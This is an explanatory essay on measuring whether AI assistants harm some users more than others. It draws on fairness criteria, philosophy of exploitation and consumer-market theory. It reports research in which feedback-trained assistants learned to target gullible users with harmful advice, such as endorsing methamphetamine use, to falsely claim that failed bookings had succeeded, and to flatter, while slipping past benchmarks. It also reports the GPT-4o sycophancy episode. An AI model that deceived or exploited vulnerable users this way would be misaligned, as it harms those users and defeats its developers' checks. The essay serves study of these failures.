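# Measuring whether AI assistants harm some groups of users more than others

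## Exploitation, discrimination and unequal quality of service

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot or agent that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. It runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask assistants about homework, symptoms and debts, and they differ widely in how well they can judge the replies and how much a bad reply would hurt them. An assistant can therefore harm some users more than others, even if it serves most of them well.

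Differential harm is the general term for harm from an assistant that is more frequent or more severe for some users than for others, whatever the cause. To measure it, researchers can borrow fairness criteria, which are statistical tests that compare how often something happens to different groups of people. Researchers could still miss an assistant that takes advantage of a few easily influenced users, depending on which users they compare and what they count as harm.

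### How assistants learn, and how they learn about their users

Developers first train the language model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns facts, grammar and probably some bad habits. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that models seem to learn manipulative behaviour from internet text. People then rate the model's replies, often by choosing the better of two. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Some also use signals from the public, such as a thumbs-up button. This training rewards whatever the raters like, including confident wrong answers if the raters mistake them for correct ones.

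The company that offers the assistant to the public (the operator) may have its own goals, such as selling subscriptions or keeping people in the app.

An assistant can get information about a user from several sources. Users state facts about themselves ("I'm 15", "my husband died in March"), many assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations, and the operator may supply a profile with a name, an age or a purchase history. Spelling, vocabulary and dialect are also clues to a user's age, schooling and first language. A vulnerable user is one who is unusually easy to influence or stands to lose more than most from bad advice. A vulnerability cue is anything in the conversation or profile that suggests a user is vulnerable. Such cues can be misleading, since someone who asks how it feels to be widowed may be researching a novel.

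### Rates and errors

Suppose an operator runs a filter to detect users in a mental-health crisis. Of 1,000 users, 50 are in crisis, so the base rate, the share of a group that has the property in question, is 5%. The filter flags 40 of the 50 users in crisis and 95 of the 950 who are not. The 10 it misses are false negatives, and the 95 it wrongly flags are false positives.

The filter misses 10 of the 50 users in crisis, a false negative rate of 20%. It wrongly flags 95 of the 950 users who are not in crisis, a false positive rate of 10%. Of the 135 users it flags, only 40, or about 30%, are in crisis. These percentages describe the same filter on the same day, but each divides by a different group of people. Much of the argument over fairness criteria is about which group to divide by.

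The harm rate is the share of conversations with a given group of users in which the assistant does something harmful. The group gap is the difference in a rate between two groups. For example, if the harm rate is 6% among teenagers and 2% among adults, the gap is four percentage points.

### From bail hearings to chats

Fairness criteria come mainly from work on bail, lending and hiring. In these settings, an algorithm produces a score to help predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, an applicant will repay a loan, or a candidate can do the job. A judge, lender or employer reads the score and makes a yes-or-no decision that affects someone else. The score can often be checked later against what happened, at least for people who were released or got the loan. The formal criteria are defined in terms of these decisions and outcomes.

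Very little of this carries over to a chat, where the person using the system is also the person it affects. The user's replies may become training data, so one user's weakness can shape how the assistant treats similar users later. Often the assistant doesn't grant or refuse anything, as in an hour's conversation about whether to leave a job, and nobody records a year later whether the advice was good. The assistant may also have only the user's phrasing to indicate who they are, whereas a bank has an applicant's details on a form. Anyone measuring a gap between groups therefore has to first decide what counts as harm and how to sort users into groups.

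### Four kinds of unequal service

Unequal quality of service, the simplest of these harms, means that some users get worse answers than others. For example, a model trained on little Swahili text may describe malaria symptoms more vaguely to a Swahili speaker than to an English speaker, even though nobody chose that result or profits from it.

An assistant discriminates by trait when the trait itself changes its reply. For example, two users might send CVs that are identical except for the name and ask what salary to request, and the one with a woman's name gets a lower figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes discrimination as wrongly depriving someone of an opportunity or benefit because of a characteristic irrelevant to the action.

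Treating all users the same can also hurt some more than others. For example, cheerful tips on fasting do most people no harm, but they may seriously harm a user with an eating disorder.

Selective exploitation means serving the assistant's or its operator's goal at a user's expense, because of a weakness that other users do not share. For example, a companion chatbot whose operator earns money for every hour of use might let most users say goodnight, but plead with users to stay if they have mentioned that they live alone.

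| Kind | Does the reply differ between users? | Source of the harm | Does the assistant or operator gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal quality of service | Yes | Gaps in what the model has learned | No |
| Discrimination by trait | Yes | A trait with no bearing on the request | Not necessarily |
| Equal treatment, unequal effect | No | Differences in users' circumstances | Not necessarily |
| Selective exploitation | Usually | A weakness that makes the harm pay | Yes |

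The last row includes the word "usually" because the operator of the companion chatbot could have it plead with everybody, knowing that only lonely people give in. The operator would still be gaining from their loneliness, but a researcher comparing the replies would find them identical.

Exploitation, unlike discrimination or abuse, requires that someone gain from the wrong. An employer who refuses to hire someone because of race discriminates, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be odd to call this exploitation, because the employer gains nothing from it. In the entry's hospital example, medical students who endure insults suffer abuse, which benefits no one in any normal sense, while interns who work long hours for low pay may be exploited, because the hospital or its patients benefit. A practice can be both discriminatory and exploitative. When American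 women could not enter law or medicine, many became teachers, and society gained a highly qualified teaching force as a result.

### What makes taking advantage unfair

Some philosophers consider exploitation a neutral idea, because a chess player who attacks a weak defence exploits a weakness and does nothing wrong. In *Exploitation*, Wood (1995) defines exploiting a person as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He denies that this is wrong by definition, though he thinks people find it shameful to do and degrading to undergo. Most writers instead include unfairness in the definition. The philosopher Richard Arneson's reason can be illustrated by a sandwich seller, who profits from a customer's hunger but does not treat the customer unfairly by charging an ordinary price.

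In the seventeenth century, John Locke in effect defined the ordinary price by comparing buyers. If anchors generally sell for 100 pounds, a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds acts unjustly. The same merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, because everyone in the first town pays the higher price. Locke's test can detect a seller who singles out one desperate buyer, but not one whose buyers are all desperate. Comparisons between users of AI assistants have the same limitation. If an operator markets a companion chatbot only to the recently bereaved, comparing its users with one another may show no difference, even if the chatbot exploits all of them.

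The philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines a fair price using a hypothetical market instead of Locke's real one. It is the price that goods would fetch under competition, with no undue pressure and no advantage in information, so that neither side profits from the other's poor judgement or special weakness. Critics answer that pressure and superior information are often innocent. For example, someone who left lunch at home is under pressure to buy it, and universities charge students to learn what their teachers already know.

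A related difficulty is deciding what "at a user's expense" means. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life. She is far better off than with no sale, but worse off by most of $1,000 than with a fair one. Similarly, a lonely person may be better off with a flattering chatbot than with none, but worse off than with an honest one. A study that compared the chatbot's users with non-users could report a benefit and miss the exploitation. Carroll and colleagues note that measuring harm as change from the user's starting point does not work either, because people change anyway and many changes are good, so some researchers try to estimate how a person would have changed without the system.

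Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how the victim became vulnerable. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that left the victim exposed. Robert Goodin considers the origin irrelevant and bases his account on a duty to protect the vulnerable. Goodin's view fits AI assistants better, because loneliness and credulity seldom result from an injustice, and so most of the conduct that worries people would not count as exploitation under Steiner's.

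### Three hard cases

An assistant can reasonably change its reply because of a user's trait if the trait is relevant to the request and the change helps the user. A ten-year-old who asks why the sky is blue, for example, is better served by three short sentences without the word "wavelength". But if the assistant guesses the trait wrong, the user can get worse service. An adult who writes simple English because it is her second language might ask about a medicine and get an answer meant for a child, with the dosage limits left out. If the assistant was reacting to signs of her nationality, she also has a complaint of discrimination.

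Suppose a travel assistant shows a $400 hotel to a user with an expensive postcode and a $150 hotel to someone else. If the more expensive hotel is better and the user would want it, this is good service. If the assistant quotes the rich user a higher price for the same room, the operator gains at that user's expense, but wealth is not a weakness, and a user who can look the price up elsewhere can refuse. Many users will not look it up because they take the assistant for an adviser on their side, and in that case their weakness is trust. Sorting users by income would then be the wrong comparison, since the operator profits from trusting people at every level of income.

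The hardest case is flattery that only lonely users reward. An assistant might compliment everyone during training, receive top ratings for it only from lonely users, and learn to flatter only them. Experiments that train assistants on simulated user feedback have produced behaviour of this general type. The flattery earns high ratings by exploiting a need for approval that other users do not have. Whether it harms lonely users is open to dispute, because a compliment is pleasant and may even help. The harm becomes hard to deny when flattery replaces something the user needed, such as the news that a business plan will fail. A satisfaction survey would be misleading here, because it would record lonely users as the best-served group.

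### Sophisticated and unsophisticated consumers

The most developed theory of how algorithms exploit consumers' weaknesses comes from the law and economics of consumer markets. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, use "algorithmic harm" to mean the exploitation of missing information or of behavioural biases, which are predictable errors of judgement. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025) extended the argument in a book, *Algorithmic Harm*. It distinguishes markets of sophisticated consumers, who are well informed and use the information well, from markets of unsophisticated consumers, who lack information or have biases such as unrealistic optimism. For each market, it compares making everyone the same offer with using an algorithm to tailor the offer to each person. In this theory, tailoring generally benefits sophisticated consumers and often harms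 unsophisticated ones.

Suppose two buyers would each get $10 worth of use from a product. The first knows this, but the second believes it is worth $15. At a uniform price of $9, both buy and gain $1, so the second buyer's mistake costs nothing. If an algorithm instead estimates the most each buyer will pay and charges that amount, the first pays $10 and breaks even, while the second pays $15 and loses $5. The seller's revenue rises from $18 to $25, and the extra $7 comes from the buyers, $1 from the first and $6 from the second.

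Suppose instead that the second buyer really does get $15 worth of use from the product, and so breaks even at $15. The seller's records of prices and sales would be the same as before, including the $5 gap between the two prices. Only information about what the product did for the buyer would distinguish the two cases. The algorithm doesn't have that information and doesn't need it, because it only has to predict willingness to pay, which reflects both taste and error.

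Personalised prices also change who buys. Suppose a product costs $6 to make and sells at a uniform price of $9. A buyer who correctly values it at $7 won't buy at that price but will at a personal price of $7, so personalised pricing allows a worthwhile sale that uniform pricing prevents. This is the main economic argument for personalised pricing, and it can favour poorer customers. But a buyer who expects $8 worth of use and would get only $4 also won't buy at $9. If he is offered a personal price of $8, he buys and loses $4, and the seller has spent $6 to make something worth $4 to him.

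Unlike a price algorithm, an assistant can persuade the second buyer that the product is worth $15.

The theory directly affects which groups to compare. In a summary for Oxford's law faculty, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen write that algorithms in consumer markets will often reduce discrimination by race and sex, and they want regulators to look also at discrimination by "information and rationality deficits". One remedy they suggest is to build into the algorithm a limit on how much worse uninformed or biased consumers may fare than informed, rational ones. This is in effect a fairness criterion that groups consumers by sophistication instead of race or sex. The two concerns overlap, because Bar-Gill and colleagues also accept that the harm can fall disproportionately on women and people of colour.

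In CEME's *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*, a think-tank review of the book, IT project manager Akin Akinbusoye objects that this division is too neat, because a person can be sophisticated about one thing and not another, and because emergencies and sudden changes of income also drive purchases. *Algorithmic Harm* answers the first objection by treating the two types as ends of a continuum and referring to the likelihood of mistakes rather than fixed classes of people. The objection about emergencies is more serious. The hiker in the desert knows exactly what the water is worth to her and reasons well, so she counts as a sophisticated consumer, yet she is also the philosophers' standard example of a victim of exploitation. A measure that sorted users only by knowledge and judgement would put her, or a user who needs a loan by Friday, in the safe group.

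In *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics*, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) replied to a set of comments in a law journal. They maintain that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. They also discuss the benefits of personalisation, the drawbacks of forbidding it, the practical difficulty of their preferred remedies, and whether an algorithm could have an unconscious.

### Whether exploitation requires intent

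The pricing algorithm in the example has no beliefs about whether $15 reflects a taste or a mistake, so it is unclear whether it can exploit anyone. Philosophers have not settled whether even a person can exploit someone by accident. Benjamin Ferguson argues that unfair gain is not enough, because unfair deals are common and usually neither side knows who got the better deal, whereas accusing someone of exploitation implies blame. On his account, the exploiter must also believe that the gain wrongs the other person, or be negligent in failing to believe it. A slaveholder who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races was still an exploiter, because he ignored the evidence against it. For an AI assistant, the negligent party would be the operator. A company that has seen in its own data who talks to its chatbot until four in the morning ought to have formed a belief about whether its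 gain wrongs those users.

A second approach infers intent from behaviour, without access to the agent's mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes such a test. Suppose an agent takes action *a* and outcome *o* follows. The agent intended *o* if some other action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent, had *a′* been guaranteed to bring about *o* too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would not have lit the fire if he could have had the money without it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

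One example from Ward and colleagues comes close to selective exploitation. A recommender system earns 1 point if a user watches and 0 if not. Users prefer either comedy or drama and watch whatever matches their preference, but they also watch anything addictive. The system can therefore earn full marks by showing people what they like or by showing everyone addictive material. Ward and colleagues then describe a hypothetical user who isn't tempted by addictive material, so the addictive strategy earns nothing. This suggests that evaluators could isolate the weakness by keeping the user's preferences fixed, removing the temptation, and checking whether the system changes its strategy. If it does, it was relying on the temptation.

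The test also shows why "did the assistant mean to hurt the user?" is a poor question. The damage that addiction does to the user isn't part of the recommender's score, so it is a side effect, like Alice's car. But Ward and colleagues count every step that is useful for reaching a goal as intended, so the user's surrender to temptation is intended where it is the step that earns the point. Almost any exploitative assistant would therefore pass a test for malice, but a test for reliance on the user's weakness could catch it.

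The method works at least roughly on language models. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a user tells GPT-4 about a heart attack, and the model says to call an ambulance. If the model drops that instruction when told that an ambulance is already on the way, it intended for the user to call one. One could likewise tell a flattering assistant that the user has already submitted a rating and see whether the compliments stop. The result would be evidence, but not proof, of whether the assistant was flattering the user to get a better rating. The behavioural test matches an agent's actual reasons only if the agent performs optimally across circumstances and adapts only to gain something, and no one should assume that of a chatbot.

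Legal scholars disagree about whether to look for intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intent might let everyone who uses such agents escape liability. They would judge the conduct by objective standards instead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) offers two substitutes, the designer's intention and the foreseeability of the harm, but acknowledges that the designer's intention becomes harder to use when a system acts autonomously. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the concept and attribute intent to AI conduct for particular legal purposes, without granting the system personhood or consciousness. The law firm Jones Walker, summarizing their argument, explains that courts already do something similar when they infer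 a defendant's intent from conduct and when they impute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

Incentives are probably the most practical stand-in to measure. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for an incentive before the public uses the assistant, by checking whether a reply that harms a vulnerable user would score higher than an honest one. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may never act on an incentive, for lack of data, training or capacity, and that it can learn to manipulate people even when no designer wanted it to.

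## How training on user feedback can teach an assistant to exploit a minority

An incentive to exploit users does harm only if an assistant learns to act on it during training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by training assistants to get high ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were gameable, meaning that a harmful reply could get a high rating from them. The assistants learned to recognise the gameable users and gave them harmful advice, while still advising nearly everyone else sensibly.

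### The training loop

In each round of training, the assistant replied to 160 simulated users. A second language model, instructed to take the user's point of view, rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The ten highest-rated conversations served as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues then adjusted the assistant to produce more replies like those in the first ten and fewer like those in the other ten, and began another round. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

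Their training method was a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. Many other methods need comparisons between two replies to the same message, which a thumbs-up button doesn't provide. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations before the experiment began. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

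### Four settings

Another model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for four settings. In therapy talk, a user tells a counselling chatbot about a problem they are tempted to give in to, such as drinking, gambling or violent anger. In the booking setting, the assistant tries to reserve a flight, hotel or restaurant table, but its tool returns an error that the user can't see. In action advice, a user wonders whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting medication. In the political setting, a user's question reveals which side they are on.

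At first, every user in all four settings gave gameable feedback. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging addictions, violence and theft. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The advice assistant left out the drawbacks of risky actions, so more of the simulated users took those risks. The political assistant agreed with even the most extreme views.

The booking assistant relies on a blind spot that all its users share, so its behavior is not selective exploitation. Williams and colleagues studied targeting in therapy conversations, where they thought it least plausible that all users would reward bad advice. They mixed gameable users with users who rewarded good advice, and gave the chatbot a profile of each user, as if from earlier conversations. The profiles implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that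 the others were independent.

### Why targeting earns the highest ratings

Suppose that 2 users in every 100 are gameable. They rate an honest reply 4 and a harmful one 9, while the other 98 rate an honest reply 8 and a harmful one 2. An assistant could then follow any of these policies:

| Policy | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
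| Harmful with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The targeted policy earns the most reward because it gives each kind of user the reply they rate highest. Training that rewards personalisation therefore also rewards exploitation when some users prefer replies that harm them.

The assistant usually has to guess which users are gameable. If the probability that a user is gameable is *p*, a harmful reply earns 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average and an honest one earns 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*). The harmful reply earns more only when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. With a base rate of 2%, harming users at random earns less than being honest, so the assistant needs a cue that a user is vulnerable. Suppose a cue appears in the messages of 18 of the 20 gameable users in every 1,000, and of 10 of the other 980. A user who shows it is gameable with a probability of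 18/28, or 64%, so the harmful reply earns more. If the cue instead appears in the messages of 49 of the other 980, the probability falls to 27% and the honest reply earns more.

In the table, targeting raises the average rating by only 0.10 points over honesty with everyone, but it can still affect training because the training loop learned from extreme ratings rather than the average. Of 160 users, about three would be gameable, and their ratings of 9 would put all three conversations among the ten that count as thumbs-up. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) make the related point in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that choosing the best few from such a large pool lets even an unlikely harmful strategy into the training data if it scores well.

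### Results with 2% gameable users

Even when only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the chatbot learned to target them while behaving properly with the great majority. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

In one example, from a model trained with 10% gameable users, a man has gone three days without methamphetamine and fears that exhaustion will cost him his job. He asks whether to take a little to get through the week. The chatbot answers this same message differently depending on his profile. It tells him to go ahead when the profile describes him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urges him to find another way when the profile describes him as willing to examine what his addiction does to his family.

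A profile that calls someone gullible is an obvious cue, so Williams and colleagues also tested weaker ones, with an even mix of gameable and other users. When they removed the profiles and left only the wording of the messages, the chatbot still learned to tell the two groups apart, though in the hardest version it needed a second exchange to do so reliably. They also gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In that 20%, the chatbot misjudged users who would have rewarded good advice and gave them bad advice.

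In another version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to harm users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. An assistant can therefore learn to treat users differently based on a trait that happens to correlate with their ratings, even one that fairness researchers would be unlikely to check.

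The same team asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its notes on the man above also mention validating his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This is weak evidence of intent, because the team's instructions repeatedly pressed the model for deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

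### Benchmarks and safeguards

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. The other measures whether it praises an argument, poem or piece of mathematics more when the user likes it. They also ran a toxicity test, in which the model completes unfinished sentences. Scores often stayed the same even for models trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, the difference from the original model disappeared. The test questions don't involve gameable users, so they don't trigger the behavior of a model that misbehaves only with those users.

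Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve some benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but no version of this filter was best in every setting, and in some cases the assistant's harmful behaviour became subtler.

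An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, detected the overt harm in the therapy and political conversations but was less reliable in the other two settings. This method also requires conversations like those used in training, which the developer has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that all the users were simulated. A language model may wrongly predict how a gullible person would rate a reply, and some of the feedback rules were unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and users in the action advice setting who took the risk always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede both points. They reply that they wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it does, and that the 2% result makes realism less important because only a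 small minority of real users has to behave like the gameable ones. This is a good reply to the objection that most people aren't so gullible, but it doesn't show that real gullible people reveal themselves clearly enough, or reward harmful advice consistently enough, for an assistant to learn to target them.

The researchers did not test real users because it would have been very costly and possibly unethical. Instead, they cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human raters about whether the models' answers were correct. The researchers expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model generally has no information about the rater and so can't adapt to an individual's weakness.

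Another limitation is that the models were small even in 2024 and are now far behind the best assistants. Williams and colleagues expected more powerful training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, the training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Commercial developers also combine user feedback with other reward signals, such as accuracy and safety, which could outweigh a small gain from targeting.

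### A follow-up on eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens reran three of the settings, leaving out booking, on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. For the main measure, an LLM judge scored how harmful each reply was, and they compared the scores for gameable users with those for everyone else.

Targeting appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. In therapy talk, larger models had smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.84 (−1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap). In action advice and politics, larger models had bigger gaps, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough on its own to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models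 had smaller gaps, as in therapy talk, only when the researchers also described users' vulnerability in the profile and removed the differences in writing style.

They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a profile that calls the user vulnerable, but are also better at exploiting hints, such as a tone that seeks approval. An evaluator who tests an assistant only with users whose profiles call them vulnerable could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

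Safety training before release offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it developed gaps in therapy conversations as large as those of the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The training method probably also helped, because it compared several replies to the same user and so could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced fairly often.

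Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether existing benchmarks could predict which models would become exploitative. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark were good predictors for action advice, but not for therapy talk. Scores on two tests of social bias, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, had no predictive value. Models with better scores on DiscrimEval, a discrimination benchmark, had smaller gaps in therapy talk but larger ones in politics. A model can apparently do well on tests of social bias and still learn to exploit gameable users.

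The study dates from 2026, but its models, which include Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are no newer than those in the original experiment. Its users were also simulated. One language model supplied their ratings, and a second often disagreed with it.

### Evidence from real products

No study has yet shown selective exploitation in a deployed assistant, and the evidence from real products is only partial.

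In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the assistant's memory of a user made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

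OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The episode supports the claim that ratings from real users can push a real assistant towards harmful agreement that standard checks miss. But OpenAI did not compare different kinds of user, so we can't tell from its account whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

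In a more controlled test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on the heart emojis that people attach to Meta AI's messages. They randomly assigned real users to different versions of the assistant. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped.

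The assistant also learned to end conversations unnecessarily with cheerful farewells, because people often leave a heart when saying goodbye. This is much milder than encouraging an addiction, and a company that profits from long conversations on its companion app would not want it, but it shows a model exploiting a quirk of real feedback.

The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where lonely users may be more common, but Han and colleagues did not analyse vulnerable users separately. Users gave a heart to only about one message in 1,000, so a small and probably unrepresentative set of reactions shaped the assistant for everyone.

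*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring differential harm among real users. The study used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of disempowerment generally rose with the user's vulnerability.

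In a separate set of over 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. Where users had acted on the assistant's advice or words in ways that didn't reflect their values, ratings were below average, partly because many of them expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem least reliable as a warning when users don't realise anything has gone wrong.

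Feedback like this could reward exploitation, but Sharma and colleagues did not show that it had. Vulnerable people may ask riskier questions, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. The researchers also used 360 artificial prompts to test a preference model, which predicts human ratings for use in training. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

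*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports evidence that people do not generally want flattery. Its experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing and sharing money. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. If most users react this way, their ratings should limit sycophancy.

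That finding is reassuring about the average user, but targeting can occur even if only a minority of users react differently. Conlon and Schwardmann found one hint of such differences: the chatbot brought choices together less among people who used AI less than once a week. Their economic tasks are also very different from an addict asking for permission.

### Preference data and personal profiles

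Ratings can also teach sycophancy indirectly, through the preference models that developers train on them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theory of how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of rating-based training. A bias in people's comparisons of responses becomes a bias in the learned reward, which training then amplifies. The paper proposes preventing training from increasing agreement with users' stated positions, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

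The initial bias toward agreeable replies may be fairly small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three collections of human preferences, and it was often largest where the user was right. It also depended on who was judging. For mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but −2.3 in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

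Information about the user had a clearer effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages written to invite agreement that the facts didn't justify. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from the match between the profile and the message, not just from the extra text.

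Even without a profile, recent commercial models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed most open to it. This gap is large, and an ordinary comparison by age, sex or race would not include a psychological trait like openness to disagreement. However, the users were invented and the two sets of messages made different claims, so some of the gap may reflect what the users said rather than how open they seemed.

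## Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration applied to an assistant

The usual comparisons by age, sex or race use demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups. An assistant can satisfy all three criteria across those groups and still exploit nearly every vulnerable user it talks to, because the comparisons don't separate vulnerable users from everyone else.

### The three criteria

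Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. *G* stands for an applicant's demographic group, *D* for the decision (1 if the bank lends, 0 if it doesn't) and *Y* for the true state, here whether the applicant would repay (1) or default (0). Then P(*D* = 1 | *G* = a) is the probability that an applicant in group a gets a loan.

Demographic parity holds if the bank lends to every group at the same rate:

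P(*D* = 1 | *G* = a) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = b)

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formally defined demographic parity as "statistical parity", allowing the rates to differ slightly between groups. They considered it inadequate on its own, because a bank could lend at the same rate to the most reliable applicants in one group and to unreliable ones in the other. The bank might even choose unreliable members of a minority on purpose, to build up a bad record that it could use to justify refusing the group later.

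Parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever the groups differ. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a bank that lent to exactly those people would violate it. Partly for this reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which compares only people whose true state is the same:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = a) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = b), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

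Equalized odds requires that every group get loans at the same rate among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. A looser version, equal opportunity, covers only those who would repay. Hardt and colleagues applied these criteria to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not have defaulted, a single cut-off score meant that black people qualified for loans much less often than white or Asian people. Cut-offs that gave every race the same loan rate, as demographic parity requires, reversed the disadvantage.

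Calibration within groups is a condition on a score, *S*, instead of a decision. It comes from research on risk scores, such as those that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define it as follows. Among people from any one group who get the score *s*, a fraction *s* must really have the predicted property:

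P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and every group *g*

Calibration aims for a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Otherwise, a judge would have reason to treat two defendants with the same score differently because of their group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who scored seven on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, more than 60% of the men reoffended, compared with less than 50% of the women.

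The three criteria generally conflict when the groups have different base rates.

### What the formulas leave open

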